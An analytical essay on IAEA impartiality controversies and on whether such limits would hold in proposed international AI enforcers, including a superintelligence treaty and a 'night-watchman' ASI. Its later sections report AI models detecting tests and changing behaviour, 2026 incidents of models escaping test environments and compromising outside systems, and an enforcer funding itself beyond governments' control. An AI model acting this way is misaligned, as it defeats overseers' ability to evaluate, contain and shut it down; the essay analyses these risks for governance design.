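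Press reports in early 1999 showed that Iraq had been at least partly right. UNSCOM had run its own eavesdropping operation, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also hidden equipment in UNSCOM's video monitoring system and used it to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. The reports came weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, so Iraq could argue that inspectors had helped choose targets.

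UNSCOM's defenders replied that it could not have found a hidden programme without intelligence, because Iraq was using its own security services to deceive inspectors. That justifies the eavesdropping to detect concealment, but not the collection of military information under cover of an inspection, which gave Iraq a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission, whose staff were to be UN employees instead of people on loan. Hans Blix, who had left the IAEA two years earlier, became its head and insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. The UNSCOM scandal was not directly about IAEA staff, because the agency ran the nuclear inspections separately, but it became a warning to any inspectorate that accepts help from intelligence agencies. The IAEA had also depended on borrowed Americans in 1991.

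### ElBaradei, Iraq and Iran

Mohamed ElBaradei got into trouble with Washington for not supporting its case for war. On 7 March 2003 he told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so the agency was right on this point.

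The United States then opposed a third term for ElBaradei, arguing that heads of UN agencies should serve only two. It found little support and dropped the objection in June 2005. ElBaradei and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

ElBaradei faced stronger criticism over Iran. In November 2003 he reported that there was no evidence so far linking Iran's undeclared work to a weapons programme, and an American official called this impossible to believe. ElBaradei complained in his memoir that American officials, with nothing to demonstrate it, told the press they "knew" Iran wanted a bomb. By 2009 Israel and France were suggesting that he was holding back a damaging annex on Iranian weapons research. He called such claims politically motivated and baseless.

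ElBaradei's successor published a long annex of this kind in 2011, and much of its material dated from ElBaradei's time. The critics were right that the agency held more information than it had published in detail. But ElBaradei had already reported the main allegations to the Board in 2008, and his recent experience with the Niger forgeries gave him reason to be cautious about papers he could not authenticate.

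Director General Mohamed ElBaradei was harder to defend when he gave political advice. In 2007 he said publicly that events had overtaken the demand for Iran to stop enriching uranium, because Iran had already learned how to do it. Western governments protested, since the Security Council was still making that demand. He may have been right about Iran's knowledge, but it was up to the Council to decide whether to keep the demand. When a Director General joins such arguments, every side can more easily dismiss his inspectors.

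### Amano and the leaked cables

Yukiya Amano faced the opposite charge. He was Japan's ambassador in Vienna when the Board chose him as director general in July 2009, after several ballots, with just enough votes for the required two-thirds. In an October 2009 cable that WikiLeaks obtained and newspapers published in late 2010, an American diplomat reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on key strategic decisions, including appointments and Iran. Amano had added that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be independent.

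Iran has cited the cables ever since, and they are damaging. They are also one side's record of private conversations with a man who owed his job partly to American support, and diplomats like to report home that a new official agrees with them. Another cable shows that the American mission hoped to influence Amano before his plans ran into the agency's bureaucracy, so it evidently expected the staff to resist.

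Amano's conduct in office is better evidence than what he told an ambassador. The 2011 annex pleased Washington, and some former inspectors, including Robert Kelley, thought it made too much of old information. But his final assessment in 2015 allowed the Board to close the file, and in 2017 and 2018 his reports kept showing that Iran was observing the nuclear deal's limits while the Trump administration was preparing to leave it. Someone who simply took American instructions would have found a way to help the administration. The record doesn't rule out a general sympathy with Washington, particularly in the early years, but it is evidence against American control.

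### Grossi and the war

Iran's charges against Rafael Grossi are harsher than anything the Americans said about ElBaradei. Iranian officials accuse him of giving Israel a pretext to attack Iran with his May 2025 report and then refusing to condemn the attack. Iranian media published what they said were captured Israeli documents showing that he had coordinated with Israel. Nobody has independently confirmed this. In late June 2025 a hardline newspaper suggested he should face execution, and Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats.

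The charge about the report is weak. The Board had asked for the report, and Grossi could hardly have left out findings because someone might misuse them. On 17 June, during the bombing, he told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, which was awkward for the governments carrying out the attacks. Iran replied that he had said it too late. The agency had never claimed such proof in its reports, though he could have stressed this before the Board voted.

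Iran has a better case when it complains that Grossi didn't condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in June 1981, the Board condemned the attack within days, and Sigvard Eklund, then Director General, said it was also an attack on the safeguards system. Grossi's general statements against such attacks are milder. His caution matches the agency's silence about who struck the Zaporizhzhia plant, but Israel and the United States announced their own attacks, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible. He was probably trying to keep both sides talking to him, but this hasn't worked with Iran.

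### The campaign for Secretary-General

Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, and he stayed in his post while he campaigned. This is a conflict of interest. The Security Council recommends the candidate, and any permanent member can veto a candidate, so for a year he was reporting on Iran to governments that could decide whether he got the job.

It is less obvious which way the conflict would push him. He needed American support, which gave him a reason to be hard on Iran, but he also needed support from Russia and China, which opposed the Western resolutions. The safest course for a candidate was to offend nobody. Yet in November 2026 he issued a report that withheld the agency's basic assurance about Iran's declared material, which would not have pleased Russia or China.

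His campaign had been going fairly well until then. In the Council's seventh informal poll, at the end of October, he received nine votes of encouragement and four against, according to the Greek outlet To Thema Online. In the ninth, on 20 November, three permanent members opposed him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026). In the tenth, on 30 November, he received seven votes for and eight against, again with three permanent members opposed, ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports. By 4 December the Council had not chosen anyone, and most diplomats were focusing on two other candidates.

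The ballots are secret, but Russia and China can account for only two of the three negative votes, so at least one of the United States, Britain and France must also have voted against him. This weakens the claim that he served Western interests, although a government could have opposed him for reasons unrelated to Iran. Even if the campaign did not affect his reports, it gave Iran a reason to claim that it did. A rule requiring a Director General to step aside before seeking another post would remove that problem with little difficulty.

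### Restraint and blindness

Washington attacked one Director General for being soft on Iran, and Tehran attacked the next two for being hard on it. Criticism from both sides doesn't prove the agency is neutral, since it could have been wrong in both directions at different times. The technical norm helped the agency in 2003, when inspectors could show, without arguing about whether the war was wise, that the evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was unsound. The norm also discouraged staff from searching a country's industry on a hunch, even when the legal text might have supported them.

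The same norm contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency gave Iraq no extra scrutiny in the 1980s despite the warnings Findlay lists: press reports of nuclear smuggling, unexplained events at Iraqi sites, Saddam Hussein's public statements about his nuclear ambitions, and Israel's bombing of the reactor. Better habits would not have changed the rules on access, but they might have led someone to question the ban on using newspaper reports.

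Staff had learned to see any search for undeclared plants as improper, so they had no accepted way to distinguish a speculative search from one based on justified suspicion. After 1991 the agency had to create that distinction through its rules on outside information. It changed its habits within a few years once governments wanted it to, so the old restraint had depended at least as much on governments' approval as on the inspectors' own convictions.

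## Would these limits hold in a powerful AI-era enforcer?

Nobody has built an international inspectorate for advanced AI, so any test of whether the IAEA's limits would hold in one must start from proposals. Three of them cover most of the range, from an agency much like the IAEA to a machine that could disarm a country.

### Three designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with a double mandate borrowed from the IAEA Statute, to spread the benefits of frontier AI (the most capable models) and to try to ensure that nobody develops it unsafely. National AI safety institutes would first test models and agree on methods, which governments would turn into common standards at summits. The agency would start checking data centres only after that, mostly from a distance. Its inspectors might eventually visit the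 largest ones and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering. The main sanction would come from a separate agreement, under which governments would refuse to export the most advanced AI chips to any state not found compliant with the agency's standards.

The second design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone, and their International Superintelligence Agency is meant to stop anyone from building it. No country could train a model using more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations), a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers would have to report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance and hand over the code. Any cluster more powerful than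 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building under continuous monitoring. The agency could also ban research, interview scientists and track where they work. A council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would supervise it by majority vote, with no vetoes. The authors call the text illustrative and its numbers guesses.

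*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), assumes that alignment works. It proposes that the major powers agree on a written specification and build a superintelligence to prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences. The system would warn a government that was preparing to attack a neighbour. If the government went ahead, the system would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The powers would check the training process, a panel would settle unclear cases, and a consensus of major powers could change the system's duties or retire it.

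The name comes from the "night-watchman state", a government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. But the proposed system would also block premature claims to outer space and stop "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. A reader of the essay objected that governments would never accept these additions because most bargaining uses some kind of leverage. A mandate that covers how governments negotiate would be broad from the start, even if no one tried to extend it.

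### What exists in late 2026

No international body can inspect an AI developer the way the IAEA inspects a reactor. The European Union comes closest to binding international rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But developers report their own computing figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them. The United States had a reporting rule from October 2023 until January 2025, when a new executive order revoked it.

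In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, and the Security Council discussed AI the same month. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion article in IPS Journal, criticizes many Council members for worrying mainly about intruding on other UN agencies.

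Norway and Finland proposed an international institution that would set standards, help with verification and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister compared it to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and more than 20 other countries support the proposal. In October, around 400 scientists asked for a body to set rules for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. Both proposals are much closer to the early stages of Belfield's plan than to the treaty draft. Even these proposals are contested, because the EU's technology commissioner thinks the AI Act is already enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

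### Is AI too different from uranium?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" emphasise that the model fits badly. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and it changes faster than institutions can respond. Private companies do much of the development, and governments don't share a sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

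Belfield replies that training a frontier model is very physical. If trends continue, the largest runs in 2030 will need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

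This is a good answer for training but not for what happens afterwards. A trained model is a file, so someone who steals or publishes it can make any number of copies without another training cluster, whereas each additional plutonium bomb needs more plutonium. An AI inspectorate that misses one secret training run might therefore have nothing left to count, while nuclear inspectors who miss one diversion can still prevent the next.

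Belfield's answer to the lack of agreement about risk is weaker. He expected tests of new models to give governments the evidence they needed. Two years later, the models are far more capable, but experts still disagree about how dangerous they are and how fast they are improving.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fits badly, because it shows what to avoid. Her examples include the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make America's lead permanent. The plan is probably the closest precedent for the night watchman, and it failed in one of the few periods when great powers seriously discussed such an idea.

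### A threshold that moves

The IAEA has been able to keep its 8 kg threshold for plutonium for decades, partly because plutonium doesn't change. Computing thresholds go out of date as programmers find ways to train equally capable AI with fewer calculations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, who call for a global "pause button" for AI training in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), expect such improvements to overtake any fixed limit soon.

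Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* every year. To keep catching that capability, a limit of 10^24 operations has to fall as well:

limit after *t* years = 10^24 ÷ *r*^*t*

| Years | Falling 3x a year | Falling 6x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

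The treaty draft exempts runs below 10^22 operations from oversight. If the thresholds stayed the same, a model that the draft bans today would fall into that range in a little over four years at the slower rate, and in about two and a half at the faster one.

The limit on chips has the same problem. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years of nonstop running to reach 10^24. Three years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days at the slower rate, or in less than four days at the faster one. Real clusters run below their maximum speed, so all these times would be longer. The agency would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and there are many more small groups than large ones.

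The draft's remedy is to ban the research that causes the drift. Countries would have to restrict work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and kinds of AI that don't use machine learning. This might well slow the drift, but it would also turn an agency that counts chips into one that decides what scientists may study. IAEA inspectors followed uranium and plutonium, so they largely avoided judging research, and they had great difficulty in Iran when they had to judge computer models and detonators.

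The draft also makes its limits easy to change. In an urgent case, the Director-General could alter the computing thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for 30 days. The council would then decide whether to keep the change, by a majority of those present and voting if its members couldn't agree within 24 hours. The council needs ten members for a quorum, so six states could redefine what everyone else may build. Under the IAEA's model agreement, by contrast, an addition to the definition of nuclear material binds a state only once that state has accepted it.

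Thresholds can also face pressure to rise. Belfield expects them to increase so that they affect only a few leading developers. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, made when the largest training runs were doubling in size about every six months. A threshold has to rise if it is meant to cover only the biggest models, but fall if it is meant to address a particular danger. If governments don't choose between these aims, the choice will be left to whoever sets the threshold.

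Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limits using broad tests of ability. When a model reached a given score with less computing power than earlier models needed, the panel would adjust the threshold. This ties each change to evidence, but someone still has to choose the tests. A treaty could reduce that discretion by fixing the formula in advance and leaving the panel to supply only the measurements.

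Inspectors would also need reliable measurements. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty most needs, such as meters built into the chips, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise what they are doing.

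### Refusing and leaving

A country can refuse the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and it can leave the NPT with three months' notice. Belfield's agency would leave states nearly as free. A country that stayed out would lose access to new chips, and the loss would grow as its existing chips became outdated within a few years. A country that could make its own chips would be hurt least. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, so it would have no right to inspect in one of the countries its members worry about most.

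The treaty draft repeats the NPT's language about "extraordinary events" that justify withdrawal, but it makes leaving very unattractive. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries may still attack the facilities of a state that has left, or that never joined, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Because a government cannot avoid enforcement by refusing membership, its position is closer to that of Iraq in 1991, where the IAEA's Action Team worked without the government's consent, than to that of an ordinary party to the NPT.

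But the draft leaves a loophole. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request, yet the inspectors need its approval. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors to prevent delays, but the draft has no rule for what happens if a government rejects everyone on them. Iran has used a similar right to bar IAEA inspectors.

The major powers would consent to the night watchman once, when they built it. After that, no single government could keep it out or switch it off. It would at least cover the strongest states, which the NPT mostly exempts. But changing its duties would take a consensus of the major powers, so any one of them could block a reduction in its authority as easily as an increase. Smaller countries would be subject to it but have no vote.

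### When inspection costs almost nothing

The IAEA spends most of its money on staff. AI systems could do much of the work that doesn't require a visit, such as reading records, comparing images and watching camera footage. If that labour became nearly free, the agency would no longer have to choose where to look, and would have no reason to check only a sample.

This could make inspections fairer. An inspectorate that examines everything doesn't have to decide which countries deserve extra attention, and donors can't influence it by paying for additional work in a particular country. Inspections could also become much more intrusive, because managers wouldn't have to consider whether another search was worth the money.

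Limits written for human inspectors would not make sense for AI inspectors. If the rule counted each copy of an AI inspector, a thousand copies would use up a reactor's yearly 50 inspector-days in little more than an hour. If it counted visits, it would not limit the amount of inspection, since one visit could involve any number of copies. A sensible rule would instead restrict what the inspectors may see and keep. The treaty draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) in a country each year, and a majority of the council could change the number. It sets no such cap on the continuous monitoring of declared chips.

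The treaty agency would still depend on its members for money, since governments would pay compulsory dues much as they do to the IAEA. The night-watchman essay leaves room for the system to earn its own money in the world economy to pay for improving itself. Governments could then no longer restrain it by refusing to pay, which is one of the few controls they could use without anyone's permission. This risk seems unnecessary, because a founding agreement could forbid the enforcer to have its own income.

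### Training the staff

At the IAEA, recruitment and office habits determine what inspectors regard as their proper work. In an AI inspectorate, training would mostly determine this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on who would control the first AI with general human-level abilities, points out that somebody has to choose the specification it follows. The most obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would also decide what the specification meant where it was unclear. AI inspectors trained this way could all come from one laboratory, possibly one they were supposed to inspect.

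Unlike the IAEA's mixed and changing staff, copies of one model would share blind spots and make the same mistakes everywhere at once. But a model's values might be steadier than a human staff's, as long as nobody retrained it. The night watchman would change, however, because its duties include improving itself so that it can safely allow other AI systems to become more powerful. People would have to check each new version, and they would understand it less well than the previous one.

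A reader of the essay doubts that even the first version would have only the intended values. The reader cites "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Training a system to keep the peace might likewise give it other goals. The finding comes from much weaker systems, so it is a reason for doubt more than a prediction.

Testing may not settle whether these limits would hold. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight works only if overseers can evaluate what they oversee. He cites evidence that recent models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour, a problem that full access to the model doesn't solve. Rost compared six oversight arrangements using his own ratings, and admits he can't tell whether the weakest ones were weak because the AI was very capable or just because they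 were poorly designed. His argument applies most clearly to the night watchman, which by definition would be more capable than the people checking it.

Reports from 2026 offer limited evidence. In several incidents, AI models got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems, so instructions and software barriers don't reliably keep today's models within their authorised scope. But nobody had trained these models as inspectors, and the scientists who cite the incidents partly blame the way companies test and contain their models. The incidents make it unwise to rely on a written mandate alone, though they don't show how a system built for a narrow job, with better containment, would behave.

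Perfectly stable values would also have a drawback. An AI staff whose values nobody could change would have kept the IAEA's old taboo on looking for undeclared plants, even after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered.

### When the verifier can also coerce

The IAEA leaves punishment to others, and Iran's latest case took 15 months to reach the Security Council. Such delays are frustrating, but they give a state time to correct a mistake, and governments can look at the evidence and decide to do nothing.

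The treaty draft also leaves military force to the member states, not the agency. Any member state could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre if it had credible evidence of a serious violation. Force should be a last resort, and the attacker would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. But it wouldn't need a vote first, because the council would review the attack only afterwards. The agency would also have powers that the IAEA lacks. It could order a training run to pause and have chips turned off if it couldn't verify their use, and its council could make a country give up hardware after a violation.

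A chip could also both verify compliance and punish violations. Belfield mentions chips that slow down or stop working unless they keep receiving a signed digital certificate. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that stops at a fixed number of operations. If a monitor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of lawful computing jobs, it would shut down 50 of every 1,000. A false alarm at a nuclear plant leads inspectors to measure again, but a false alarm from a chip monitor might leave a hospital without its computers until somebody fixed the error. Requiring a person to confirm each shutdown would prevent many such mistakes, though it would take time.

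Speed is the best argument for combining the two functions. A frontier training run takes months, so a referral after 15 months could come when the dangerous model already exists. An automatic shutdown would also be safe from a veto by a permanent member of the Security Council. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the treaty draft says, it is reasonable to accept many false alarms to prevent it. People who think the danger is smaller or further away will find that trade-off terrible, and this disagreement probably matters more than any design detail.

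The night watchman would observe, judge and disarm by itself. The proposal suggests dividing it into separate systems, one to decide on an action, another to check that it falls within the mandate and a third to carry it out. That would help if the systems could fail independently, but three systems trained on similar data by the same people might well make the same mistake.

### Rules, weakness and outsiders

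Some of the IAEA's limits have lasted because they are written into its agreements, others because the agency is too weak to do more, and several because governments can refuse to cooperate.

| Limit on the IAEA | What has kept it in place | In a powerful AI enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It follows nuclear material | Written rules | Computing limits need constant revision, so the procedure for revising them becomes the real limit |
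| States can refuse wider access or leave | Written rules, and governments that control the sites | Holds in Belfield's agency; costly in the treaty draft; gone with the night watchman |
| It can afford only so many inspections | Weakness, and governments that set the budget | The weakness disappears if AI labour is cheap; governments keep some control if they alone supply money and chips |
| Staff stick to technical findings | Habit, and governments' approval | Depends on whoever trains the system |
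| Others do the coercing | Weakness, and the Security Council's authority | Partly lost in the treaty draft; gone with the night watchman |

Limits that exist only because an agency is weak are the easiest to lose, because cheaper inspectors and better sensors would remove them without anyone breaking a rule or voting for a change. The IAEA never searched every laboratory in a country because it lacked the means, so an agency designer would be wrong to conclude from its record that inspectorates are naturally restrained.

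Written rules would last longer, but only if somebody could make the enforcer obey them. Governments can ignore or expel an IAEA inspector who exceeds his authority. They could not do that to a system able to disarm them, so the same treaty rule would protect them much less.

Outsiders' power over the IAEA is the most useful limit to copy, but also the hardest to combine with a strong enforcer. Belfield's agency would need governments for access, money and penalties, which should keep it narrow but would also expose it to the kind of refusal the IAEA has met in Iran. Each step towards the night watchman makes refusal harder for both cheating and honest governments.

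### Can designers build the limits in?

Optimists think a machine could keep to its mandate better than people do. A human inspector looking for biological weapons can't forget the other secrets he sees, but a commenter on the night-watchman essay suggests that designers could wipe an AI inspector's memory after each search, so that only its report left the building. This would address the kind of spying that discredited UNSCOM, and it is an advantage over human inspectors if outsiders can confirm the wipe. Another commenter replies that nobody would trust the promise by default, and that governments would be tempted to use an existing search power for other purposes.

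Rivals could also check each other. In one version of the night-watchman proposal, a Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, while an American system oversaw everyone else. This would keep someone in the arrangement strong enough to object, which a written specification cannot do. But the author leaves open what would happen if the two disagreed, for example over an invasion of Taiwan. Another commenter favours a joint council of AI systems and human overseers, but thinks the founding powers would always be tempted to break away and seize a decisive lead. He considers the council a stepping stone and doubts it would be stable for long.

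Forethought recommends an explicitly temporary arrangement for the first such project, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a set number of years. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent. An end date removes the need to design a permanent government for a world that nobody yet understands. But it doesn't guarantee that the powers will shrink. The NPT also began with a fixed term, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

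An end date works on a human agency because its money and legal authority run out. A superintelligence could carry on without either if it controlled its own computers. Governments would therefore need to control something it couldn't replace, and the chips Belfield describes suggest a way. The enforcer could be restricted to hardware that stops working unless several governments regularly renew its licence. Sceptics would doubt that this could restrain a system cleverer than its designers. Even if it did, any of those governments could turn off the enforcer just before breaking the rules.
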